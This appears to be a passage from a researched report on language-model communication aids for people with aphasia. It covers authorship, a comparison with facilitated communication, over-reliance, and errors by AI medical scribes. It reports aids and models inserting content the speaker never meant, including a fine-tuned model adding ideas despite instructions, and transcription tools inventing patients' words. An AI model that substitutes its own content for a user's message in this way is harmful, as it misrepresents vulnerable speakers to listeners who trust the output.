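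Pictures also introduced errors. When one man entered "soup", the software drew a book labelled "noun". A request to go to a restaurant for Sunday brunch produced a picture of a picnic in a meadow, and a user who trusted it would have rejected a correct note.

Even a clear "no" could lead the software to make the wrong suggestions. One woman rejected a picture of a sandwich because she wanted a vegetarian one. The software treated the whole idea as wrong and offered a sandwich, a wrap and a burger. Participants preferred to use pictures to remember words or show other people what they meant, rather than to check their own messages.

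People liked having sentences read aloud, and several asked for slow, repeated playback. One valued the combination of reading, listening and correcting. The study did not compare how many errors people caught with and without playback, so it does not show how much playback helps them catch errors.

The keyword tool was popular partly because it offered several sentences and partly because it had buttons for requests, questions and facts. The buttons let the user specify, for example, whether "walk dog" is a plan or a request, which a model might otherwise have to guess.

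All four prototypes sometimes produced text that did not match what the user meant. A woman who wanted to ask about buying a ticket entered "employee, date, theater" and got a question about whether the employee was working there that day. Another message, meant to thank a friend for paying for dinner, became "Michelle thank you at the diner last night." A man who said he went to London "for to eat" received a diary entry about celebrating Eid there. He called it "not good at all" and was much happier with a revised version about sushi.

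The participants evidently noticed many of these errors, which were fairly obvious. Subtler errors are harder to judge. A man with severe aphasia spoke in fragments about a statue of Mary, candles and praying, and the diary turned them into a fluent account of a "memorable" part of a visit. He was pleased that it had organised his words, but he may not have checked every detail.

The test conditions were also easier than everyday use. Researchers operated the software while participants only spoke or typed, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the feedback too positive. Participants did not have to find the right button while a stranger waited. The models were also old, and current ones would probably avoid many of the cruder mistakes.

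### Ways to confirm a sentence

Each method of confirmation helps with some errors and misses others.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, yes or no | Quick, with little to read | Makes it easy to agree; "no" doesn't show what is wrong |
| Several sentences | The user can compare meanings | More to read, and all of them may be wrong |
| "None of these" | The user can refuse every option | The user still has no sentence |
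| Pictures | Help people who read poorly | The picture may be wrong, and negation is hard to draw |
| Reading aloud | Helps people who listen better than they read | Takes time and can't separate words that sound alike |
| Recording again | Gives speech recognition another chance | Tiring, and the same wrong word may come out |

Offering the user several sentences helps only if they differ in meaning, as "I feel tired now" and "I feel fine now" do. Three ways of saying "I feel fine now" may give the impression of a real choice without offering one.

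Any list of options needs a "none of these" button, because the list may not include what the user meant. Without the button, the user would have to accept a wrong option or abandon the message.

Sentence length also matters. Mao and colleagues told the keyword tool to write no more than ten words per sentence, but several participants still found the results too complex. One woman said that she repeats words when she is nervous and that speech recognition picks up the repetitions, so if she records again after a failed first attempt, she might well give the software worse input.

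When a wrong message could cause serious harm, a sensible design would show the likely alternatives side by side. An aid could show "one tablet" and "two tablets" with matching pictures, read both aloud and offer "none of these" as another option. This would be far too slow for ordinary conversation, so designers would need to reserve it for topics such as medicines, pain and consent.

### How therapists check understanding

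Speech and language therapists have long dealt with the same problem without language models. In one widely taught method, Supported Conversation for Adults with Aphasia, the communication partner learns to help with both understanding and expression. Hinckley and Jayes (2023), in *Person-centered care for people with aphasia*, describe the method's three parts as "message in", "message out" and "verify".

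The partner uses short, simple sentences, gestures, drawings and written keywords to help the person understand. The partner helps the person express a message by allowing plenty of time, asking yes/no or fixed-choice questions, and encouraging gestures, drawing or writing. The partner then checks that each has understood the other.

If a man seems to say that he took two tablets, for example, his nurse might write "1" and "2", hold up fingers and ask him to point. If he points to "2" but then says yes when she asks, "So you took one?", she knows that his "yes" is unreliable at that moment. An aid with a single confirmation button would not detect this.

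Gestures can provide evidence that does not depend on words. In *Challenges and Strategies in Interviewing People With Acquired Brain Injury*, a patient who could not find a word made a rubbing movement. The interviewer asked, "Yes, you rub?" and the patient agreed. The interviewer had reason to trust the patient's agreement because it matched the movement.

The method also aims to make people more willing to speak up. *Exploring supported conversation with familial caregivers of persons with dementia* explains that people with aphasia may hold back because they expect others to think them incompetent. Partners therefore learn to show, in words and behaviour, that they see the person as competent. Someone who feels respected may find it easier to say "no, that's wrong", but this show of respect is harder to build into software.

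Staff can learn the basics fairly quickly. The training took one day in *Patient-centred communication intervention study to evaluate nurse-patient interactions in complex continuing care* and two hours in *Improving Care for People With Aphasia*. *Improving Care for People With Aphasia* notes that untrained hospital staff frequently talk to relatives instead of the patient. Hinckley and Jayes warn that relatives may not report a patient's wishes accurately, although they accept that a substitute is sometimes necessary when impairment is very severe.

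Relying on a trained partner makes the speaker less independent. One of the women who tried the picture check often asks her husband to explain what she is thinking. She hoped the software would let her explain it herself, because "We gotta speak for ourselves". A shop assistant is also unlikely to be trained, so outside clinics and families the speaker would often have to use the aid without this help.

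### A speaker whose language is intact

Casey Harrell has ALS, which has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. His thinking remained clear, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Electrodes in his brain record activity when he tries to speak. Software turns that activity into likely speech sounds, then turns the sounds into words with the help of language models.

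*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly two years of use, including more than 3,800 hours at home. The words appear on a screen as Harrell tries to say them. When he finishes, he can correct the text with his eyes or a cursor. He then rates it and decides whether a synthetic voice, modelled on his voice before the illness, should read it aloud. The researchers told him to rate the text "correct" only if every word was exactly what he had tried to say, down to singular and plural.

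| Harrell's rating | Share of 183,060 sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

In formal tests with sentences shown on a screen, the software got more than 99% of words right. The results at home look much worse partly because one wrong word makes the whole sentence wrong. The user's sentences averaged about 11 words, so at 99% accuracy roughly one in ten would contain an error if errors were independent. He also often ran several sentences together and came to prefer speaking silently, which tired him less but was less accurate.

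No one but Harrell would have noticed some of the errors. He marked one word wrong in "thank you and i will have this later", which is a natural reply. He told the researchers that he accidentally pressed the wrong rating on fewer than 1% of sentences, but they could not check this independently.

The software at first got nearly 47% of Harrell's sentences wrong. Yet if he missed 1% of those errors, fewer than 1% of the sentences he rated "correct" at once would contain one. The figure is 3.6% in the invented example, where the model is wrong only 15% of the time but the user misses a fifth of its mistakes.

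Even so, Harrell left about a third of his sentences with at least one error. For the first few months, he had no way to correct them on the screen. After that, correcting them took effort, and a mostly correct sentence was often good enough. But he knew which sentences were wrong, so if a listener misunderstood one that mattered, he could clarify it in his next sentence.

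## Whose words they are

Casey Harrell could compare each sentence with the exact words he had tried to say. People with aphasia may only be able to compare a sentence with the message they want to convey, and it may fit that message without being in their own words.

Suppose a man wants to thank a friend for a meal and manages only "dinner" and "good". His aid produces "Thank you for a truly wonderful evening." He did enjoy the evening, so the sentence is accurate, but he may never have called anything "truly wonderful". He might still approve it because it is close enough and his friend is waiting. A person's own words can also be inaccurate, as when the woman said "Monday" but meant Wednesday.

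Beneteau (2026) contrasts speech generated by language models with conventional speech-generating aids, which speak exactly what the user puts in. Even conventional aids raise some questions about authorship, since a therapist or relative often chooses the stored phrases. But the user knows which phrase each button plays before pressing it.

### Three tests of authorship

Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, separate the person who creates the intent from whoever generates the content of the message. Building on that distinction, three tests help to establish whose words an aid has spoken:

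- *Origin.* Who supplied the content?
- *Wording.* Who controlled the choice of words?
- *Disowning.* Can the speaker refuse the sentence before the aid says it, or take it back afterwards?

The table applies them to three of the five degrees of intervention, using the same utterance about reading as before.

| Use of the model | Origin | Wording | What the speaker must check to disown it |
|---|---|---|---|
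| Word repair: "I read paragraph. And then I can make sentence." | The speaker, apart from two nouns | Mostly the speaker | Two words |
| Reconstruction: "I read books and then I can make notes" | The speaker and the model | Mostly the model | The whole sentence |
| Composition from keywords: "I've been practising my reading, and I can write sentences again." | Mostly the model | The model, unless the speaker edits it | Several claims, including some the speaker never made |

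The number of words a model adds is a poor guide to authorship. If someone says "I want to ___ the treatment" and the model fills the gap with "start" or "stop", that one word determines the meaning of the whole message.

Composition has a different problem, because one sentence can make several claims. The sentence in the table implies that the speaker has been practising, can write sentences and once could not. A yes/no button accepts or rejects the whole sentence, so someone who agrees with only two of these claims cannot use it to reject just the third.

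The tests can also give different results for the same sentence. A person who picks one of three generated sentences has little control over the wording but may be able to reject all three. A person who supplies the message but accepts a bad version of it because they are worn out is the source of the content but was not really free to reject the result.

### Style, speed and control

In an early trial of language models, described in *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 users of communication aids try suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. Participants thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but felt it was important that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences.

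In one example, a partner asks how it is going and the user types "OK". The suggested replies include "I'm doing well, thanks" and "Not bad, how are you". The first is more cheerful than "OK", and the second adds a question the user did not ask.

*Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller, 2024) reports a consultation with people at a UK conference on communication aids. The group saw many possible benefits but stressed that users must be the real authors of what an aid produces. It broadly supported a code of practice but was less clear about what the code should contain.

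People may accept less control when they are short of time. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven users of communication aids about humour, then had five of them try four tools for making jokes during a conversation. Three of the tools let the user steer the joke by choosing keywords or parts of the transcript, and the fourth wrote a joke automatically.

A researcher asked one woman for her opinion of pineapple on pizza, and she let the automatic tool answer. The answer compared the taste to "a funky dance party in your mouth". She was one of two participants who liked this tool best. When asked how well it had matched her intentions, she said, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it".

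Weinberg and colleagues conclude that aid users will trade some control for speed when timing is critical. The evidence is thin. Only four people tried the automatic tool. One typed all his remarks himself, probably because his on-screen keyboard covered the suggestions. Another requested at least 24 new suggestions and used three, all after editing. The conversations were role-plays about subjects such as pizza and fancy dress, where it matters little if a joke isn't quite the user's own. The same people might want far more control over a sentence about their health.

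### A model trained on one man's messages

An obvious remedy for generic wording is to train the model on the user's own words. Tobias Weinberg, who lost his speech as a teenager, tried this on himself. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he saved everything he typed in face-to-face conversation for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on these messages, and he used the resulting aid for three months. It suggested how to continue as he typed, and he could accept the whole suggestion or only its first few words.

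He accepted suggested words in 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%), most often a single word. On average, he rated his control over how the aid represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5. In one message, which mixed Spanish and English, he typed 8 of the 25 words and the model wrote the rest. He felt that the message described his research just as he would, and he recognised the style and could have stopped the model at any word.

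The model also introduced new ideas, although it was instructed not to. While he was describing a study, it added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." He had not intended to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate. Over time, he noticed the model steering conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary.

The training messages also did not fully represent him. Because the app saved everything, he began to avoid swearing and dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then filtered out messages that he did not want to disclose or that software judged offensive, so the model learned to write more politely than he did.

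Listeners were sometimes unsure whether the words were Weinberg's or the model's. He usually shows people his screen while he types, and some mistook the model's suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The friend could not tell which messages the model had contributed to, though there were very few.

This is one person's experience, and he was also the researcher and developer. But Draxler and colleagues (2024), cited by Weinberg and colleagues, found a similar ambivalence in other writers, who often didn't feel they owned text written by AI but still named themselves as its author. Personalising the text did not solve this. People felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence over the result.

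When an aid speaks in a convincing copy of someone's voice, listeners may assume that the words are also that person's own. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person's choice of words from the accent, tone and rhythm in which an aid speaks them. Weinberg was delighted to find a synthetic voice that reflected his Argentine background, but the accent began to shift, sometimes mid-sentence, after the supplier updated its software.

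### What carries over to aphasia

These findings come mostly from people whose main difficulty is producing speech. Weinberg has a neuro-motor disease and types fluently, and *I, Robot?* limits its conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments. Participants in the humour study had conditions such as cerebral palsy, autism, a neuromuscular condition or a head injury. The paper describes none of them as having aphasia, though a head injury can affect language and the paper reports no language tests. Valencia's participants and the conference group were mixed, so their views are not specific to aphasia.

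People with aphasia very probably also want to sound like themselves and face the risk that listeners will wonder who is speaking. Time pressure may be an even greater problem for them, because finding a better word can take minutes.

People with severe aphasia are much less likely to have the sense of control that Weinberg had. He rejected nearly all the model's suggestions because he could read them at a glance and type his own version at about 31 words a minute. Someone with severe aphasia may be unable to do either, and might accept far more suggestions that sound nothing like them.

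Training data would also be harder to obtain. An adult with aphasia usually had an established way of speaking before the stroke, and old emails or messages might help a model imitate it. But those messages could make new sentences reflect a job the person has left or opinions they no longer hold.

### Facilitated communication

Professionals have been badly wrong about authorship before. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand, arm or shoulder while the person points to letters. The method began in Australia, where Rosemary Crossley used it with teenagers with cerebral palsy in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*. It later spread to people with autism and intellectual disabilities. People who had shown little or no language seemed to produce fluent messages, and many families and clinicians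 concluded that these people had been mentally able all along but physically unable to express themselves.

The messages had serious consequences. A court allowed a girl to leave an institution and go to school after she appeared to ask for this through a facilitator. In the United States, several facilitated messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

Researchers tested authorship by controlling what the facilitator knew. In a typical test, the disabled person sees a picture that the facilitator cannot see, then types its name with the facilitator's help. In some trials both see the same picture, and in others they unknowingly see different ones. If the person sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup and the typed answer is "cup", the answer must have come from the facilitator. In a similar test, called message passing, someone tells the person a piece of news while the facilitator is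 out of the room, and the facilitator then returns to help type it.

By 2014, 27 peer-reviewed studies had compared trials in which the facilitator knew the answer with trials in which the facilitator did not. Another 13 had used only the second kind. The evidence overwhelmingly showed that facilitators were writing the messages, often without realising it.

ASHA's 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, calls the method discredited and advises against any use of it. It warns that false abuse allegations have caused harm and that the method can delay access to aids that work. As many as 19 other organisations have taken similar positions. The National Autism Center extends the criticism to newer variants, including Spelling to Communicate and the Rapid Prompting Method, because research has not shown that the disabled person is the author of the messages.

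The method still has defenders. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* points out that the method's original aim was to withdraw physical support as the person became more proficient. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that users influence how the messages are written. Style is weak evidence, though, because a facilitator could write differently for each person without meaning to.

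Defenders also argue that formal tests make people anxious, which could explain wrong answers but not why those answers match what only the facilitator saw. The concern about facilitator influence no longer applies if someone learns to type without help, and ASHA explicitly excludes independent typing from its criticism.

Many defenders ask others to presume that a disabled person is competent. This is a decent starting point, but it can't establish who wrote a particular message. Elleseff writes in *Whose Voice Is It?* that "presuming competence does not mean presuming authorship."

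### How far the comparison holds

Griffiths and colleagues see a relevant similarity between facilitated communication and some uses of language models. They are concerned only with aids in which another person, or the software itself, supplies the prompt.

They used ChatGPT to simulate an aid that answers a partner automatically. The partner mentioned the rain and a pub crawl, and the chatbot replied with friendly enthusiasm. The conversation sounded natural, but the supposed user had contributed nothing. In a second simulation, they gave the chatbot a short profile of a woman from Mansfield, and it said that she was "a huge fan of Marvel Comics". If a carer had written the profile, the aid would be expressing the carer's idea of her.

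Both simulations fail the test of origin, just as facilitated communication does. The resemblance is weaker when someone with aphasia says "walk dog" and a model expands it, because the person has audibly supplied part of the message without help. Developers can also keep the recording, the prompt and the output to see exactly what the model added, whereas nobody can make such a record of a facilitator's slight pressure on someone's wrist.

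The most important difference between a language-model aid and facilitated communication is that the aid's user can refuse a sentence without the model's help. In facilitated communication, the facilitator also controls the answer to "Is that what you meant?" This difference disappears if a relative chooses the keywords and guides the user's finger to the "yes" button, and it is much smaller for someone who cannot understand the sentence well enough to refuse it.

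### A blinded test for a language-model aid

Researchers could adapt the picture test to find out how much of a message comes from the model. The speaker would see one of four pictures that differ in one detail, such as whether a man is pouring tea into a cup, a shoe, a plant pot or a sink. The speaker would describe it through the aid and approve or reject the result. A listener who didn't know which picture the speaker saw would then use the approved sentence to pick one of the four. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

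The comparison would need several conditions:

| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Speaker without the aid | How much the person can already get across |
| Speaker with the aid, no hint in the prompt | Whether the aid helps |
| Speaker with the aid, prompt describes the wrong picture | Whether the model overrides the speaker |
| Model without any speech, no hint in the prompt | How often a typical guess happens to be right |

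Suppose the speaker sees a shoe, the prompt describes a cup and the aid produces a sentence about a cup. The model may have replaced the speaker's word with one from the prompt, or the speaker may have said "cup" by mistake. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking the recording and by counting how often "cup" appears when the prompt contains no hint. They should also score each sentence before and after the speaker approves it. The first score would show where the content came from, and the second would show whether the speaker managed to reject what the model had added.

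Unlike the tests of facilitated communication, this test would probably not produce one result that applies to every user, because the same aid might convey one person's messages faithfully and invent much of another's. Participants would also have to consent beforehand to prompts that might be misleading.

To check whether the wording suits the speaker, which pictures cannot show, *It's Complicated* suggests having users review their own logs and rate how much control they kept over their messages.

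### The case against sole authorship

There is a good argument that all this sets the wrong standard, because people build conversations together. Griffiths and colleagues themselves describe a therapist helping a child tell a story about a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt and who else was there, and the child selects "nervous", "me" and "Mom" on an aid. The story is still the child's, even though the therapist's questions shape it. The woman with aphasia who kept repeating "grad" also needed somebody else to say "graduation".

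Fluent speakers often get help with their words. Politicians read speeches that other people wrote, and office workers send replies that their email software suggested. Few would deny that these people have communicated. Requiring a man with aphasia to compose every word himself would hold him to a standard that many fluent speakers don't meet, and if his aphasia is severe, it might prevent him from saying anything.

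People who use an aid without a language model can't always say what they want either. One woman in the humour study by Weinberg and colleagues said that she sometimes has to sacrifice what she would like to say because it is too long. A model that lets her say more may bring her closer to what she would like to say, even if it supplies some of the words.

An aid user writing in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait* deliberately chose AI for both wording and voice. The writer welcomes questions about consent and whose words these are, but has noticed that other people's worries are almost always about authenticity. Such worries can also do harm. *It's Complicated* warns that AI features may lead conversation partners to believe wrongly that the software controls the message. For example, a patient who refuses an injection would be worse off if the nurse dismissed the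 refusal as a computer's guess.

This argument shows that speakers need not control all of their wording, but it is weaker against the tests of origin and disowning. When a friend offers "graduation", both people hear who said it, and the woman can shake her head. A politician can read the draft and cross out a line. The user of an aid deserves the same chance to reject wording, but may not understand all of the sentence it produces, and the listener normally hears only the finished sentence.

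A fairer standard would let the model choose words freely as long as the speaker initiates the message and can refuse the result. The less able someone is to refuse, the more reason the model has to stay close to what they said, even if the sentence is less fluent. An aid could also keep the original words next to the finished sentence. If the friend later teased the man about his "truly wonderful evening", he could show that he had said only "dinner" and "good".

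## Over-reliance by speakers, listeners and services

Over-reliance means trusting a system's output more than its reliability warrants. An aid can be reliable enough for thanking a friend for dinner but not for telling a nurse about medication.

Researchers usually judge over-reliance by what people do, not by how they feel about a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* as people accepting wrong output or handing over a task they should have kept. So someone who distrusts an aid can still over-rely on it, for instance by accepting wrong output because a queue is forming behind them.

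### Dependence, bias and lost skill

A person can depend completely on a tool without over-relying on it. Someone may be unable to read a menu without glasses, but the glasses work, and if the prescription is wrong the print looks blurred. A person with severe aphasia may need a language-model aid just as much, but the aid's wrong sentences look as clear as its right ones, so the user can't tell from the output alone when to stop trusting it.

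| Term | Meaning | Example with a communication aid |
|---|---|---|
| Justified dependence | Needing a tool that works well enough for the purpose | A woman orders lunch through her aid every day and gets what she wants |
| Over-reliance | Trusting output more than its reliability warrants | A nurse acts on "I took one tablet" without checking |
| Automation bias | A tendency to favour a machine's answer over other evidence | The nurse believes the aid although the patient is holding up two fingers |
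| Deskilling | Losing an ability through disuse | A man stops trying to say his daughter's name because the aid says it for him |
| Under-reliance | Ignoring or rejecting output that is reliable enough | A doctor disregards a correct message and asks the patient's wife |

Automation bias and time pressure can both cause over-reliance. Deskilling is a separate problem, since an aid could weaken someone's speech even if every sentence it produced were right. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of generative AI, combines over-reliance and deskilling by defining over-reliance as excessive delegation at the expense of one's own capabilities. That definition fits aphasia badly, because the person's language was already impaired before they started using the aid. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, recommends distinguishing reliance,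 trust and dependency.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is arguably a minor worry if people who use calculators lose some skill at mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. An aid that speaks for someone is less reliable than a calculator, and communication is a much broader skill.

A wrong sentence can also get through even if the speaker isn't over-relying on the model. For example, someone with global aphasia might tap "yes" under a sentence he can't read. A clinic that treats that tap as proof of what he meant is over-relying on his ability to check the sentence.

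### Whether an aid replaces practice

People with aphasia recover language partly by using it, so an aid that speaks for them could in theory slow their recovery. The amount of practice seems to matter. *Communication makes intensive language therapy more efficient* (Pulvermüller, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier trials in which at least five hours of therapy a week reliably improved chronic aphasia, while fewer hours did not. Increasing therapy from six to twelve hours brought no further gain, and trials soon after a stroke did not confirm that more intensive therapy helps.

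The kind of practice may matter too. Pulvermüller's team gave 44 people with chronic aphasia 12.5 hours of therapy a week for two weeks. One group named and described pictures, while the other used the same pictures in card games to make requests and plan activities. Only the second group improved significantly on the language tests, and its depression scores also fell. The trial was small, and the final tests were within two working days of the last session.

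Making requests and plans is also what people would do with an aid. A man who uses one to order his own lunch, instead of leaving it to his wife, may get more of this practice, provided he still does some of the talking. He gets much less if he taps a picture of a sandwich and the model writes the rest.

Some aphasia therapies restrict ways of communicating other than speech so that people have to speak. *Results of the COMPARE trial of Constraint-induced or Multimodality Aphasia Therapy* (Rose, Nickels and colleagues, 2022) compared a therapy of this kind with one that let people gesture, draw and write, and with usual care alone. People in the restricted group could not use pen and paper or communication devices, and barriers on the table limited their gestures. Both therapy groups had about 30 hours of therapy over two weeks. The analysis included 201 people across the three groups.

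After treatment, the two therapy groups' Aphasia Quotients differed by 0.004 points (95% confidence interval roughly −1.8 to 1.8), so banning devices brought no measurable advantage. Neither therapy beat usual care on the Aphasia Quotient, though both improved word-finding, everyday communication and quality of life. The result is reassuring about gestures and pencils, but it provides little evidence about software that finishes sentences, particularly over months or years.

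*Speech therapy for poststroke aphasia* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 trials with 931 participants. Therapy that combined speech with gesture, drawing and writing ranked highest for quality of life, although only two of the trials included it. No therapy was clearly better than no treatment for any single language skill. *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* warns that teaching carers not to respond to gestures may cause more frustration and communication breakdowns.

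Chen, Nagano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond behavior*, call it a "persistent myth" that communication aids hinder speech. They point to studies in which language improved after people learned to use an aid. They explain this by learned non-use, in which people stop trying to speak because their attempts keep failing. An aid that helps more attempts succeed could keep them trying. But the evidence is limited, and an early feasibility study found only a trend towards larger gains with an aid than with usual care.

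This evidence is also mostly about older aids, which require the user to find each word or picture and put them in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that this repeated work helps to reactivate language. A model that writes the whole sentence removes much of that work, though with an aid that starts from the user's own speech, such as R-SPEAK, the user at least still tries to speak. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) similarly concludes that the harm to students' learning comes from how they use the tools, rather than from use itself.

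### One man's year with ChatGPT

The most direct evidence on how a language model affects a person's own writing comes from one patient. *Harnessing AI for aphasia* (Allen, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 75-year-old former software engineer who had moderate conduction aphasia eight years after his stroke. He wanted to write his autobiography but could not put the story together alone.

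He had ten weekly sessions with a student therapist. He wrote without ChatGPT for 25 minutes, sometimes with the therapist's help, then used ChatGPT for the next 25 minutes to edit or expand his sentences. The bottom row of the table adds up the published counts for each type of error, including awkward wording.

| Measure | Without ChatGPT, first five sessions | Without ChatGPT, last five | With ChatGPT, first five | With ChatGPT, last five |
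|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 36 | 9 | 17 | 32 |
| Average words per sentence | 10 | 13 | 35 | 22 |
| Errors | 70 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

His unaided output fell by three-quarters, which could suggest that his skill was fading from disuse. He made fewer errors in total, but only because he wrote less. His errors per sentence rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

Allen and colleagues suggest that the patient was attempting more complex sentences and so had less capacity to write many. The share of complex and compound sentences rose from 36% to 56%, although their number fell from 13 to 5. He may also have saved his effort for the second half of the session, when ChatGPT would help. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because there was no comparison patient and no series of unaided sessions beforehand. He was also having other speech therapy at the time.

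A year later he was still using ChatGPT, but with a clinician's help, to write song lyrics and create images. He had stopped using it to edit his writing, which by then consisted of emails and social media posts. That doesn't suggest he had become unable to write without it, though the follow-up did not test his writing or how well he could use ChatGPT alone.

This man finished a book he could not write unaided, which is a considerable achievement, and proudly gave copies to friends and family. His case shows that this is possible, but it can't show whether ChatGPT strengthened or weakened his own writing, or whether someone without his technical background and a therapist's support would manage as well.

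It is also unclear how much of the book was his own. Allen and colleagues scored wording, grammar and punctuation, but did not report checking whether ChatGPT's sentences matched what he meant. He found ChatGPT useful for background information and for recalling historical events, so it may have supplied some of the content.

### Why listeners stop asking

Suppose a nurse asks a patient what he has taken, and he answers, "Tablet... two... no... two." She can tell from the pauses and the "no" that she should check. If his communication aid turns this into "I took two tablets" in a smooth voice, she loses that warning, even though the sentence depends on a guess about what the "no" meant.

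People who speak quickly, with few and short pauses, sound more confident, and the same cues work in synthetic speech, according to *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a study of how speech, text and charts convey uncertainty. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a review of research on words such as "um", reports that synthetic speech sounded more confident without fillers, and that adding delays and fillers made listeners think a system was less certain of its answers.

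People with aphasia, though, often hesitate for reasons other than uncertainty. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) separates uncertainty, a speaker's state of mind, from disfluencies, which a listener can hear. A woman with aphasia who needs ten seconds to say "Wednesday" may be quite sure of the day. Yet earlier research cited in *Um, er* (2016) found that listeners tend to think people who pause and say "um" know less. If a communication aid spoke for her in a fluent voice, listeners might stop underestimating what she knows, but the fluency could also make them trust the model's sentence too much.

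Showing listeners the original words may not fully solve this. *Um, er* describes an experiment in which all 28 participants judged an interviewee more certain when they heard the recording than when they read the transcript. A listener who reads a halting transcript might therefore think the speaker was less certain than they sounded.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether listeners trust a communication aid's sentences too much, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of machine output. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Multiplying this rate by how often each model was overconfident gave an estimated risk of over-reliance of nearly 10% even for GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested. The participants were judging answers to questions, but someone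 listening to a communication aid thinks she is hearing a person describe his own life, which normally gives her more reason to believe what she hears.

A synthetic voice may affect people's decisions without changing how much they say they trust it. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked 218 people to decide whether to salt roads before a cold night. Salting cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $3,000. Forecasts in a synthetic voice led to riskier decisions, but participants did not rate them as more trustworthy. Asking nurses whether they trust an aid might therefore not reveal whether its voice affects their decisions. The forecasts also stated the odds, and the voice slowed down on words such as "could", whereas an aid's sentences normally include no warning that they might be wrong.

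Listeners are also poor at detecting machine edits to speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study of fake speech, they did worse than chance when only a few words had been changed. Their quality ratings suggested that they sensed a difference, but they did not act on it. When a person uses an aid, the whole sentence is synthetic, so listeners cannot tell from the voice which words the model added.

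A communication aid could signal its uncertainty in words. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect how far people rely on a chatbot. But if an aid produced the sentence "I'm not sure, but I took two tablets", a nurse could easily think the patient was unsure.

Fluency also benefits the speaker. People who use communication aids typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech, according to Weinberg and colleagues. *It's Complicated* notes that this slowness can give partners a negative view of the user. But Weinberg and colleagues report in their study of humour that some users worry that relying on AI text will make them seem unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort.

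### Aids in place of people

A hospital that buys tablets with a language-model aid may decide it no longer needs to train nurses in supported conversation or call a therapist before a difficult discussion. How often this happens is unclear, but the temptation is obvious when staff are short of time.

The evidence does not support services replacing therapists with software. In the autobiography case, the therapist prompted the man, showed him what to do and gave him a flow chart of instructions for ChatGPT. The case did not test the software without a therapist. *Augmentative and alternative communication intervention for in-patient individuals with post-stroke aphasia*, the plan for a hospital trial, presents communication aids as an addition to speech and language therapy.

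A human interpreter can also do things that a model may not, such as stopping the conversation, telling the doctor that an answer was unclear and taking responsibility for a mistake. *More Than Just Access* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for blind people who ask AI to read documents or describe scenes. They may find it less awkward to ask a machine for everyday help, but they lose the personal contact and have nobody to hold responsible for the answer. Someone with aphasia might gladly accept this trade-off when buying a train ticket but regret it when discussing surgery.

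### Automatic notes of medical visits

Patients can also encounter a language model they did not choose. Ambient AI scribes record a medical visit, transcribe it and draft the doctor's notes. In 2024, around 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used Whisper to document visits, according to Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*.

Total use in 2026 is hard to establish, but it is clearly growing. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* cites a trial with 238 doctors and 72,369 visits, in which one AI scribe cut documentation time by 9.5%. Clinicians also reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports a test of six products for primary care. None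 was consistently free of errors, and all six left out words at least once.

No published study appears to have examined these scribes with patients who have aphasia or dysarthria. The closest evidence is still that an old version of Whisper invented text when transcribing AphasiaBank interviews, which were not medical visits. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a survey in palliative medicine, reports that even for patients in general, little is known about the types of error scribes make and the harm those errors cause. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

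An AI scribe has to work out who said what, and *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, warns that it may record a clinician's question as the patient's statement. Aphasia could make this error more common, because good communication with someone who has aphasia involves asking many questions. If a doctor asks "Is the pain in your chest?" and the patient shakes his head, a microphone picks up only the question, and the note could wrongly record chest pain.

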